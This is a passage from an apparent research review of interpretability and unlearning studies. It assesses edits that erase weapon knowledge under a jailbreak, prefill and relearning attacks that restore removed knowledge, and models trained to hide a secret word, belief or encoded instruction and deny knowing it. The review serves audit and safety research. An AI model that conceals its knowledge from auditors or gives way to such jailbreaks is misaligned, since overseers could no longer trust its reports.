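The first of their two methods, Supervised Control, needs a hidden state to aim at. In Chen and colleagues' illustration, the model completes a sentence about the location of the world's highest mountain with "Himalayas". The researcher runs a second prompt, about the highest mountain in Alaska, and picks a hidden state that the model describes as "Denali". Training moves one layer's output on the first prompt towards that state, and the edited model answers "Alaska". The loss, which is the quantity that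 training tries to make as small as possible, is

L(θ) = ‖v − f(h(ℓ−1); θ)ᵢ‖²

where v is the target state, h(ℓ−1) stands for the hidden states entering layer ℓ, f is the layer's computation with weights θ, and i is the position of the edited token. The loss is the squared distance between the state that the layer produces and the state that the researcher wants. A second term penalizes changes to the layer's output on ordinary Wikipedia text, to limit side effects.

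The formula contains only vectors. Descriptions help the researcher choose which state to change and which state to move it toward, but a researcher could choose the same states another way and make the same edit. A successful edit therefore shows that the chosen states affect behaviour. It supports the descriptions only if they led to a better choice than the researcher would have made without them.

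Chen and colleagues first tried the method on 844 simple facts that the model knew. For each fact, they edited the first two layers whose descriptions gave the original answer. The model then gave the new answer to 58.40% of the original prompts and 36.12% of paraphrased ones, and still answered 90.43% of unrelated prompts correctly. ROME, an established method for editing facts, scored 50.95%, 33.29% and 94.94%, but it needs more memory, and the researchers could only find targets for it in the last five layers. They rank the methods by the harmonic mean of the three scores, which they report as 59.77% for their method and 56.92% for ROME. Recalculating from the three scores gives 53.7% and 49.8%, which doesn't change the ranking.

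The researchers do not report making the same edits at layers whose descriptions did not mention the answer, so it is unclear whether the descriptions had identified the right layers.

### The experiment on humans and aliens

The moral experiment has a better control. Chen and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which the model had to set priorities between humans and aliens, and added an instruction that it must treat humans as more important. They edited layer 6 using one pair of states, an input and a target that read as an idea of equality. The edit took two updates and 20 seconds. They tested the model on 100 scenarios it had not seen during the edit.

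| Model | Favoured humans | Favoured equality | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Edited with the chosen states | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| Edited with random states | 95% | 1% | 4% |

With random states (last row), the model still favoured humans almost every time. The result therefore depended on which states the researchers used, since not just any small disturbance of the layer made the model ignore the instruction. The paper's "95% effective rate" is the difference between 96% and 1%, so it already accounts for the control.

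The control used a random input and a random target, so we can't tell which of them mattered. A researcher could keep the original input and use a target state about an unrelated subject, such as the weather. If the model still favoured humans, we could attribute the real edit's effect to the idea of equality in its target. The random edit should also change the layer's output by about as much as the real one, since a weaker edit would have less effect whatever its content.

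Another missing comparison is the same scenarios without the instruction. Llama 2 might favour equality by default, in which case the edit could have worked by weakening the instruction's effect and returning the model to its usual answer. Prompts that told the model to rank aliens above humans would also help. If the edit gave the model a preference for equality, it should favour equality under both instructions.

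### Whether a successful edit shows where a belief is

The control also provides no evidence about layer 6. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how much a successful edit reveals about location. The experiments used Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry out the attention step in each layer. Earlier research had used probes to find 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and had made the model more truthful by adding a vector to those heads' outputs.

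When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit at 16 random heads, it often had no noticeable effect, which made the 16 chosen heads look special. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, random heads often worked as well as the chosen ones, and both were about as effective as training across all the heads. When they edited only one head at a time, five of 24 randomly picked heads performed about as well as the full training, and none of the five had stood out in the probe.

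Supervised Control also uses training to find its edit, so it could plausibly succeed at layers that have no special connection to the ranking of humans and aliens. Chen and colleagues used random states to test the content of the edit, while Wang and Veitch tested its location with random heads. A similar test of location for the moral experiment would target equality states from several other layers, including some whose descriptions mention neither species. If those edits worked equally well, the description at layer 6 would not have helped in deciding where to edit.

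*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that edits of this kind don't show whether the edited component is necessary for the behaviour, or the best one to edit. The moral experiment is good evidence that a state about equality can change the model's answer, but much weaker evidence that the original description was right about why the model had favoured humans.

### Reinforcement Control

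Chen and colleagues' second method, Reinforcement Control, needs no target state. The model describes the output of a layer, an evaluator judges the description, and the judgement becomes a reward of +1 or −1. The evaluator can be a person or a language model. The loss is

L(θ) = −R · (h · c) / ‖c‖²

where h is the layer's output at the chosen token, R is the reward for its description, and c is a copy of h that training treats as a constant. The copy has the same value as h, so the fraction always equals 1. Its purpose is to give training a direction to follow, which the text of a description cannot do. Differentiating the loss shows that each update pushes h by an amount proportional to

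R · c / ‖c‖²

A reward of +1 pushes the state further in the direction it already points, and a reward of −1 pushes it back.

The penalty applies to the whole vector. If a state contains the weapon's name, the user's wish to build it and a list of materials, training discourages all three, even if only the materials led to the bad judgement. The formula also doesn't specify what should replace the penalized state. Any state with an acceptable description earns a reward, which could include a state that makes the describing model refuse.

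### The erasure experiment

Chen and colleagues used Reinforcement Control to try to erase the harmful knowledge they had read from the model's hidden states when it refused a request. They edited layer 15 on one prompt, a plain question about how to build a Molotov cocktail. Llama 2 itself scored the descriptions, giving −1 to any it classified as containing harmful objects. The eight updates took about four minutes. The researchers then made 388 harmful requests on many subjects, using the jailbreak from their discussion of urgency, which they had not used in the edit.

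| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers without the jailbreak | 1.84% | 1.79% |
| Harmful answers with the jailbreak | 89.06% | 4.4% |
| Known facts answered correctly | 100% | 95.85% |

The paper's introduction reports a reduction of 84.66%, which is the difference in percentage points between 89.06% and 4.4%. In relative terms, the edit removed about 95% of the harmful answers, so the reported figure understates the effect on this test.

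All 388 requests in the test used the same jailbreak template, so an edit that made the model resist this template would do well on every request. We don't know how well it would have done against other jailbreaks.

The researchers also ran no control with random targets, although they had used one in the moral experiment. They could have made eight updates with randomly assigned rewards, or penalized states from a harmless question. Without either comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from penalizing harmful descriptions and how much from disturbing layer 15.

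The check on known facts reused the 844 facts from the earlier test. The model had answered all of them correctly before the edit, so a score of 95.85% means it lost about 35. This is reassuring about general knowledge, but simple facts are a poor test for excessive caution. A model could answer nearly all of them and still refuse a harmless question about the weapon's history. Chen and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests.

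### Erased knowledge or stronger refusal

After an edit meant to remove its knowledge of one weapon, the model also stopped answering questions about credit card fraud, sabotage of a competitor's business and other unrelated crimes. Removing only the weapon knowledge should have left its knowledge of card fraud intact. When asked about card fraud, the model replied that it could not give instructions because this was illegal and unethical, so it could evidently still identify the request and give a reason for declining it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge on their project page that the edited model "refuses to answer questions about other unrelated harmful behaviors".

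If the edit had erased only knowledge about the weapon, the jailbroken model should have given incorrect instructions for it while still describing card fraud correctly. A stronger tendency to refuse explains the actual result more simply, because the model can refuse requests about any crime.

Very little training can produce a habit of refusing. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied models that had lost their safety training. After further training on 100 harmful examples, a Llama 3 model complied with 95.5% of harmful requests. After then training on a single refusal to explain how to bypass security checks, it complied with none. The same method reduced a Mistral model's rate from 98.5% to 16.4%, below its original 23.6%. The refusal contained no information about most of the crimes in the test, so it can hardly have erased what the model knew about them. Training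 on one refusal also changed the weights in much the same direction as training on a whole set. However, these models had lost the habit of refusing, which Llama 2 still had, and the main tests used plain requests instead of jailbreaks.

The refusal account has difficulty with jailbreaks. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary refusal training with several methods meant to remove harmful knowledge. They trained models on 100 harmful requests and tested them on 100 others. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of figures is for unseen requests in a prefill attack, which is similar to Chen and colleagues' jailbreak.

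| Training | Harmful answers under the prefill attack | Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless examples only | 87% | 4.0% |
| Refusal training | 88% | 4.4% |
| RMU | 0% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 0% | 5.2% |
| Safe Unlearning | 0% | 29.6% |

RMU trains a model to move its hidden states for harmful text towards a random vector, and Circuit Breaker trains it to turn them at right angles to the original ones. Safe Unlearning lowers the probability of harmful answers and also trains the model to refuse. All three stopped the attack on subjects their training had not covered, while ordinary refusal training made no difference.

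Zhang and colleagues call this a "ripple effect", in which a model that unlearns theft also unlearns bomb-making. They suggest it happens because the hidden states of harmful answers cluster together, whatever the crime. If they are right, Chen and colleagues' edit could have erased knowledge about card fraud after all.

But their main measure of unlearning was how improbable harmful answers had become, and a model can assign an answer a low probability while retaining the knowledge in it. For example, the probability of starting a response to a harmful request with "Here are some steps to consider" fell from 0.35 to practically zero, while the probability of a similar opening after a question about business etiquette in Japan stayed at about 0.93. The model could still introduce a list, but had learned to avoid doing so in harmful contexts. After Safe Unlearning, Llama also gave useful answers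 to 97% of harmless questions on related subjects, such as how cash machines work.

These results suggest Reinforcement Control may have done more than ordinary refusal training. It changed hidden states directly, as RMU and Circuit Breaker do, and could have prevented the model from continuing a harmful answer even after a compliant opening. This would still change what the model can or will write but leave the knowledge in its weights. Clustered hidden states also fit this explanation, since the model could have learned to avoid whatever harmful answers have in common.

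### Tests that would tell them apart

Lost knowledge and stronger refusal lead to different predictions about the edited model.

| Test | If the knowledge is gone | If the model only withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Other jailbreaks | The model complies but gets the details wrong | Some attacks produce correct answers |
| Subtracting the direction for refusal | The model complies but gets the details wrong | Correct answers return |
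| Harmless or multiple-choice questions that depend on the same facts | It guesses | It answers correctly |
| Brief retraining on other subjects | The facts stay lost | The facts return |
| Harmless questions that sound dangerous | It answers as before | It may refuse more often |

No row is conclusive by itself. Subtracting one direction might leave another safeguard in place. An edit could also both remove some knowledge and strengthen refusal, so a researcher should run the tests separately on the weapon and on unrelated crimes. If the tests showed that the model had lost knowledge about the weapon but was withholding knowledge about fraud, both accounts would be partly right.

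Reading the hidden states again after the edit would be less informative. Chen and colleagues' second grid contains far fewer harmful keywords than the first, but if the edited model also wrote those descriptions, the edit could have made it less likely to write the keywords, whatever the states contained. Having the original model describe the edited model's states would avoid this problem. Even then, a grid with few harmful keywords wouldn't be an independent check, because the edit rewarded harmless descriptions.

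The last row of the table needs questions close to the removed subject. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), for example, removed several historical topics from a model and then asked it 400 questions about neighbouring topics, each in ten wordings. The model refused or broke down in 4.2% of its answers, ranging from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. An average over unrelated facts, like the one in the SelfIE paper, would hide such differences.

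Some unlearning methods deliberately use refusal. *RULE* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to refuse questions about the material it should forget. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* treats forgetting and refusal as separate goals. One part of the training suppresses the answer, and another teaches the model to respond that it doesn't know.

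### Whether removed knowledge returns

In studies from 2025 and 2026, removed knowledge usually comes back when researchers retrain the model a little. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that retraining could reverse leading removal methods within 16 steps, sometimes in one. TAR, a method designed to withstand such retraining, was the exception and held up in eight of nine attempts.

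*Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained models on 10% or 30% of the removed facts and tested them on the rest, to avoid teaching them the tested facts again. Accuracy on the removed facts had been zero after unlearning, but much of the knowledge came back. In most of the models, it also came back after training on 1,000 ordinary instructions. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites a case in which training on questions about one set of fictional authors brought back facts about others, when the questions had the same form. The new questions could not have taught the model those facts, so it most likely regained the habit of answering that kind of question.

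Resistance to a jailbreak is poor evidence of erasure, as results for RMU show. RMU stopped every prefill attack in the comparison above, but in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining a model treated with RMU raised its accuracy on questions about dangerous biology and cyberattacks by 27 percentage points. In an experiment described in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, researchers removed certain directions from the hidden states of an RMU-treated model without changing any weights. Its accuracy on the biology questions rose to 64.7%, about the same as the 64.4% it scored before unlearning. The survey reports that unlearning and safety training both mainly obscure knowledge. *SoK* (2025), another review, reaches a similar conclusion about methods that train a model to make the unwanted text less probable.

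Researchers disagree about how easily the knowledge returns. According to the survey, ten unrelated examples were enough to restore most of a model's dangerous abilities after RMU. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested methods of the same kind, found that a few relevant examples restored the knowledge but unrelated ones did not.

Unlearning may be fragile because it changes the wrong part of a model's hidden states. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) divides the states into dominant components, the directions in which they vary most, and minor ones. Existing methods mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining easily reversed those changes. A method that concentrated on the minor components reduced how much knowledge retraining recovered. Sturdier unlearning therefore seems possible, but a model that recovers little may have lost more than the targeted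 knowledge. In the TRIAGE experiments, some models recovered little because their general behaviour had collapsed. Chen and colleagues' edited model still answered most simple factual questions, so its general behaviour probably had not collapsed, but they report no retraining test.

Such a test would need its own control. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that retraining can introduce knowledge about the removed material even when it uses only material the model was meant to keep. A failed attempt can mislead as well, because the right way to restore the knowledge may depend on how somebody removed it. A researcher should therefore give the same retraining to a model that never learned the facts, such as one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, and compare

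retained knowledge ≈ gain of the edited model − gain of the model that never knew

If retraining raised the edited model's accuracy from 25% to 55% and the other model's from 25% to 30%, about 25 points of the edited model's 30-point gain would be evidence of knowledge that the edit had left behind. The two models should be as similar as possible in size and general ability, since a more capable model may learn faster from the same examples.

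## Whether descriptions report the model or only its input

An auditor who reads a model's hidden states usually has the prompt as well. A description of those states helps only if it contains something the auditor couldn't work out from the prompt, but a paraphrase of the prompt can look just as revealing. Li and colleagues tested whether descriptions contain privileged information, their term for information that an observer can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

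The hidden state at a given token depends only on the text up to that token and the model's weights. If a description contains a correct fact missing from the text, the fact must come from the weights of either the inspected model or the describing model. SelfIE uses the same model for both, so the source of the weapon materials remained unclear.

### Answering from the text alone

Earlier papers had tested descriptions on simple facts. The prompt might mention Japan, and the describing model would have to name the country's currency from the hidden states. Li and colleagues took six tasks of this kind and added a text-only baseline, in which a model reads the prompt and the question but receives no hidden states.

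They compared this baseline with Patchscopes and with a trained decoder. Patchscopes read the hidden state of a single token, while the decoder read the hidden states of every token in the prompt. The decoder was trained on LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's set of questions and answers about hidden states. All three methods used the same underlying model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 8B. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

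| Task | Trained decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Dish and country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete and playing position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Average, Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

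The six task rows are for Llama. On average, the text-only model matched the trained decoder with Llama and beat it with Ministral. Patchscopes scored far lower with both Llama and Ministral, although it had one attempt per layer of the describing model and only one had to succeed.

With Llama, the decoder did significantly better than the text-only model on both questions about athletes. This could be a sign of privileged information or an effect of the scoring. The decoder had learned from LatentQA to answer briefly, while the text-only model tended to write longer answers that might not reach the answer within 20 tokens. With Ministral, the decoder scored five points lower than the text-only model on athletes' sports.

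Li and colleagues argue that a method with access to privileged information should have beaten the baseline. That is a lot to expect on these tasks, because the text-only model can answer questions about currencies as well as the inspected model can. A decoder that read "yen" in the hidden state for Japan would score no higher than a model that had learned the answer in training. The tie shows that these tasks can't distinguish a decoder that reads the hidden state from one that answers from its own training, so they shouldn't be used as evidence of reading.

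The same problem affects the comparison between Patchscopes and probes described earlier, which also used factual questions. A small probe trained on a few dozen examples has no general knowledge, so it can output the name of a company's chief executive only if the hidden state contains the name. A describing model can instead supply the name from its own training, as long as it can identify the company from the hidden state.

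### Rebuilding the prompt from hidden states

A describing model could answer from memory only if it could identify the prompt's topic from the hidden states. To measure how much of the prompt can be recovered from these states, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct text from hidden states, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a public text collection. They then applied these models to the six tasks.

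1. Run Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt and copy its hidden states at layer 15.
2. Have the reconstruction model write out the prompt from those hidden states.
3. Give the reconstructed prompt and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, without any hidden states.

With the hidden states of all tokens, this procedure averaged 0.64 across the six tasks, the same as with the real prompt, so the reconstruction kept practically everything needed to answer these questions.

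A single hidden state preserved less. The better of two reconstruction models led to an average of about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. Patchscopes did clearly better on athletes and stars, perhaps because one vector doesn't preserve enough of a rare name to recover its spelling. But Patchscopes again had many attempts. When it was limited to the hidden state from layer 15 and one insertion layer, its average fell to about 0.10.

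The experiment shows that a describing model could recover the prompt and use it to answer, but not that any describing model does so. Li and colleagues present this only as a viable alternative explanation. For an auditor, it means that details from the prompt will routinely appear in descriptions, even if the inspected model didn't use them.

### When the two models know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the inspected model, Llama 3.1 8B, on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but left the describing model unchanged. In one version of the data, the attributes suited the names, so a person with a name typical of a country usually came from there. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes. In the third,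 they made up both the names and the attributes.

The table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over the six attributes.

| What the inspected model had learned | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trained decoder named the right country for 72% of the people when the attributes matched their names, but for only 3% after shuffling. It had apparently been guessing from the names. The researchers also tested hidden states from the model that had learned the shuffled attributes. The answers still fitted the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. Most of Patchscopes' remaining 12% came from sports and board games, where there are few possible answers, so repeated attempts can find the right one by luck.

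Li and colleagues tested whether the zeros in the last row could be due to the facts being absent from the hidden states. They used a larger set of made-up people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. A linear probe got 25% right on average, compared with about 10% expected from guessing among ten equally common answers, so the hidden states probably contained some of the information. When the researchers taught the describing model the same facts, Patchscopes reached 35% and the trained decoder 24%.

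They then reversed the arrangement, with an ordinary Llama as the inspected model and a describing model that had learned about the made-up people.

| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 35% | 24% |
| Describing model only | 37% | 27% |

The descriptions were about as accurate whether the inspected model had learned about these people or never encountered them. Li and colleagues write that a faithful method should have scored zero in the last row. That standard is slightly too strict, because a method can guess some answers correctly, especially with an attempt at every layer. But guessing would raise both rows, so it can't explain why the inspected model's knowledge made no difference. The result supports the rival explanation of SelfIE's lists of weapon materials, that the describing run supplied them.

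The results are limited in scope because Li and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter models and mostly factual questions, although they report the same trends on other kinds of task. Their decoder was also trained only on LatentQA. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that decoders with more varied training recovered biographical facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning and that were absent from the input. The zeros may therefore reflect a weakness of the methods Li and colleagues tested, which better decoders may overcome.

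They propose a test that doesn't need made-up people. A researcher would collect questions that the describing model and the inspected model answer differently, then give the describing model the inspected model's hidden states. If the describing model's answers moved closer to the inspected model's, the hidden states must have conveyed something about the inspected model's knowledge.

### Text inversion

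An activation oracle is a trained decoder that answers free-form questions about hidden states. One training task in *Activation Oracles* is to predict the words before or after the position of a hidden state. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) warn in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* that an oracle can use this skill to answer other questions by recovering the nearby text and paraphrasing it, which they call text inversion. Their post *current activation oracles are hard to use* puts the word-prediction task at about 600,000 of roughly a million training examples.

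Suppose a reasoning model has just written about modular arithmetic and is about to correct itself. If the oracle's output is that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have detected the uncertainty or only the topic. To tell which, a researcher needs cases where the nearby text is the same but the model's state should differ.

Jakkli and colleagues created such cases with 25 pairs of problems. One in each pair contained all the necessary information, and the other left some out, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. From the written reasoning of Qwen3 32B, they picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in work on either version. The oracle had to judge from the hidden states at these phrases whether information was missing. It gave the same judgement for both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never correctly identified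 what was missing. It also reported missing information for 59% of the phrases from complete problems.

The oracle did little better on two other tasks:

- **Answers that follow the user's opinion.** Qwen had changed its answer to a moral question because the user expressed a preference, but its written reasoning did not mention the user. The oracle distinguished ten of these cases from ten ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60.
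- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to give the answer to a problem before the model had written it. It kept producing the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

Some of the information may not have been in the hidden states. The model may not have computed the sum before it began to write, and it may not keep track of missing information at every phrase. A probe on the hidden states from the moral questions reached an AUROC of 0.77, but this is probably an overestimate because the researchers tested the probe on its training examples. Without a good probe result on new examples, we can't tell how much information the oracle failed to read and how much was never there.

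The oracle seemed more successful at explaining why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers excluded those that a language model could give from the preceding text. In 15 cases, they then changed the earlier reasoning so that Qwen would abandon it for a different reason, without changing the tokens that the oracle read. In one calculation, they replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the words "units digit" came immediately before those tokens. Whenever the oracle correctly followed a change, it repeated a keyword from that nearby text.

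Text inversion can't account for all the results. When the researchers weakly steered a model by adding a vector for pirates to its hidden states, its text barely changed. A language model that read the text didn't detect the change, but the oracle did. Torrielli and colleagues also found that the same prompt produced different descriptions in models trained to conceal different words. In both cases, researchers had altered the model, and such alterations may be easier to detect than a model's ordinary reasoning.

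Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve the oracles with better conversational data, hidden states from more layers and other changes. They describe the capability gains as marginal, although the improved oracles were easier to use.

Jakkli and colleagues also tested the oracle without hidden states, on subjects that Qwen's developers had trained the model to avoid, such as the persecution of Falun Gong. The oracle is a further-trained copy of Qwen, so it already has the facts. It revealed censored information more readily when it received no hidden states, and they suggest that oracle training partly undoes the model's refusals. If so, a trained decoder may discuss forbidden material because its training weakened its refusals, even if it has read nothing from the hidden states. They recommend testing these decoders without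 hidden states as a standard check.

### Predicting what an edited prompt would do

Descriptions might still help an auditor explain a model's behaviour, even if they contain no new facts. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of real conversations and other prompts. All four researchers also co-wrote *Activation Oracles*, so they had no obvious reason to favour a negative result.

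In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The names of the function's two parameters, "max" and "min", caused the mistake. Gemma made it in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

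The researchers automated this kind of investigation. One language model looked for unexpected behaviour, proposed causes and edited the prompt to test them. Each edit then became a claim, for example that renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. The researchers left out edits with effects in between. The false claims were still plausible, because the investigating model had chosen each one to test.

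Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict which claims were true. In one condition it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the others it could also consult one of three tools that read the inspected model's hidden states: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The measure of interest was

gain = accuracy with the tool − accuracy with the transcript alone

None of the tools produced a gain for either inspected model, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3 8B. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

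The tools' output improved some of Opus's predictions, but in other cases it misled Opus or lacked the relevant information. The outputs almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. For claims that turned out to be true, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

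SelfIE's account of the jailbreak has the same gap, because Chen and colleagues had to infer that the urgency in the descriptions made the model comply. In the newer experiment, a far more capable model with better tools had the same kind of evidence, but it predicted the effects of edits no better than it could from the transcript.

The test favours the transcript, because every cause that an edit can reveal is in the prompt. It doesn't cover causes that no edit can isolate, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result negative evidence for those harder cases too, since tools that can't explain behaviour when the answer is available may not do better when it isn't. They also barred the predictor from intervening on the model, so the result doesn't apply to steering or patching. Nobody knows how high a perfect reader of hidden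 states could score, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edited prompt.

People who use these tools often defend them as a source of hypotheses to test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published case studies in which researchers had used natural language autoencoders in this way. One concerned a model that answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In all four cases, Opus could guess the hypothesis from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditor could therefore ask a capable model for hypotheses first, and then check whether the hidden states yield any others.

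The researchers also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The training improved the models' predictions, but a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour equally well. This agrees with most of Zeng and colleagues' findings on self-prediction and provides no evidence that the models used privileged information about themselves.

### What would be new about a refused request

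In the Molotov cocktail example, the auditor can see the user's question and the model's refusal before reading any hidden states, so much of what a description might contain is already available.

| Content of the description | Where else the auditor could find it |
|---|---|
| The name of the weapon and the user's wish to build one | The prompt |
| The danger or illegality of the request | Any capable model's reading of the prompt |
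| The model's unwillingness to help | Its reply |
| Common knowledge about the weapon | The describing model's own training |
| A specific detail that only the inspected model has learned | Nowhere else, unless the inspected model can be made to state it |

Only the last row would be privileged information. A mistake could be evidence of it, just as a correct detail could. Suppose the inspected model had learned a false step that other models don't know. If another model included that step when describing the inspected model's hidden states, the describing model would be unlikely to have supplied it. SelfIE can't provide this evidence, because a model that describes its own hidden states would make the same mistake in both runs.

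An auditor with a trained decoder should therefore ask it the same question with and without the hidden states. The invented figures below illustrate how much the two answers could differ when an expert checks each for 20 specific details.

| What the decoder receives | Correct details |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 4 |
| The question and the prompt as text | 11 |
| The question and the hidden states | 12 |

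An auditor who left out the first two rows might report that the hidden states revealed 12 details. When those rows are included, the only evidence that the hidden states contributed anything is a single detail, which could be due to chance. The auditor should also compare the answers detail by detail over several runs, because even if the totals are similar, the hidden states might reveal something that never appears in the text-only answers.

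A stronger test would use the same decoder to describe the model's hidden states before and after an attempt to erase the knowledge. If the decoder could read harmless facts from both versions of the model but described steps of the procedure only for the original, neither the prompt nor the decoder's own knowledge could explain the difference.

The details may also be the least reliable part of a description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treated an autoencoder's description of a hidden state as the true account and tested whether the half of the autoencoder that rebuilds hidden states could distinguish it from false ones. That half picked the true account over descriptions of hidden states from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the false account was the true one with a single claim changed, it picked the true one only 60.2% of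 the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points.

Denamganaï attributes this to the autoencoder's training, which rewards a description when the original hidden state can be reconstructed from it, but never for ruling out a similar account that is false. The experiment covers one autoencoder, whose false claims were about the content of the conversation, so an auditor can check them by reading it. But if a description gives an amount or a temperature for a procedure that the model refused to write out, the conversation contains nothing to check it against.

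## Models with planted secrets

Researchers can train a model to use a piece of information while concealing it, then test whether an auditor can discover it. Because they chose the secret, they have a known answer to check descriptions against. If they also keep the secret out of the prompt, a decoder can't find it by paraphrasing the prompt. And if the decoder is a copy of the model from before this training, it can't supply the secret from its own weights either. The SelfIE demonstrations had none of these safeguards.

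### A word, a belief and an instruction

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained models to play Taboo, a game in which one player describes a word without saying it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write conversations in which an assistant gives hints about a common noun and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. They then trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, on these conversations, each copy with a different noun. The noun never appears in the conversations, so each model must have inferred it to learn to give hints of its own.

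Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) added two more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. The first is a hidden belief about the user's gender. They trained Gemma on 500 first-person questions, on subjects such as health, with answers that always suited a woman or always suited a man. They also trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The second is a concealed instruction, such as to reply in Polish. They gave the instruction to Llama 3.3 70B in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters, and trained the model to follow it without revealing it.

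The concealed instruction is the weakest of the three tests of reading hidden states, because the prompt contains it in encoded form, while the word and the user's gender exist only in the weights. Llama could already decode some Base64 before this training, so a decoder built on Llama might recover the encoded string and translate it.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that depended on those secrets. For example, they asked the Taboo models to give hints about a word of the models' choice. The models with planted secrets scored about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt.

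The way researchers plant a secret can make it too easy to find. In an earlier draft of the second paper, the word and gender models were trained without unrelated conversations, which biased their hidden states so strongly towards the secret that interpretability methods were "unrealistically effective". Cywiński and colleagues then added ten times as much unrelated material.

### Finding the secrets without a trained decoder

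The first paper compared methods that used only the model's text with two that read its hidden states. Each method had ten attempts per model.

| Method | Models whose word it found at least once | Correct guesses overall |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Writing the start of its reply, before any hints | 15% | 2% |
| Writing the start of its reply, after three turns of the game | 70% | 57.5% |
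| Having another model guess from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% | 12% |

With five guesses per attempt, the logit lens found the word in 75% of the models and the sparse autoencoder in 55%. But a model using only the hints did better with a single guess. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model concealing a harmful objective is unlikely to give such hints. Hidden states from a run full of hints are still a poor test of a decoder, since it could recover the hints and guess the word from them.

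The second paper therefore also used prompts that demand the secret, which the model can refuse without revealing anything. Writing the start of the model's reply, or of the user's next message, revealed the user's gender and the concealed instructions more than 90% of the time. Methods that read hidden states also helped with both, but less. Almost every method failed to reveal the secret word, but asking for it in another language while writing the start of the reply helped considerably, apparently because the training had suppressed the English word more than the idea.

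Cywiński and colleagues explain the poor results from hidden states by noting that a model can refuse to reveal a secret without retrieving it. Its hidden states then contain the secret in only some runs. The same could be true of a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon.

### How decoders came to be trained

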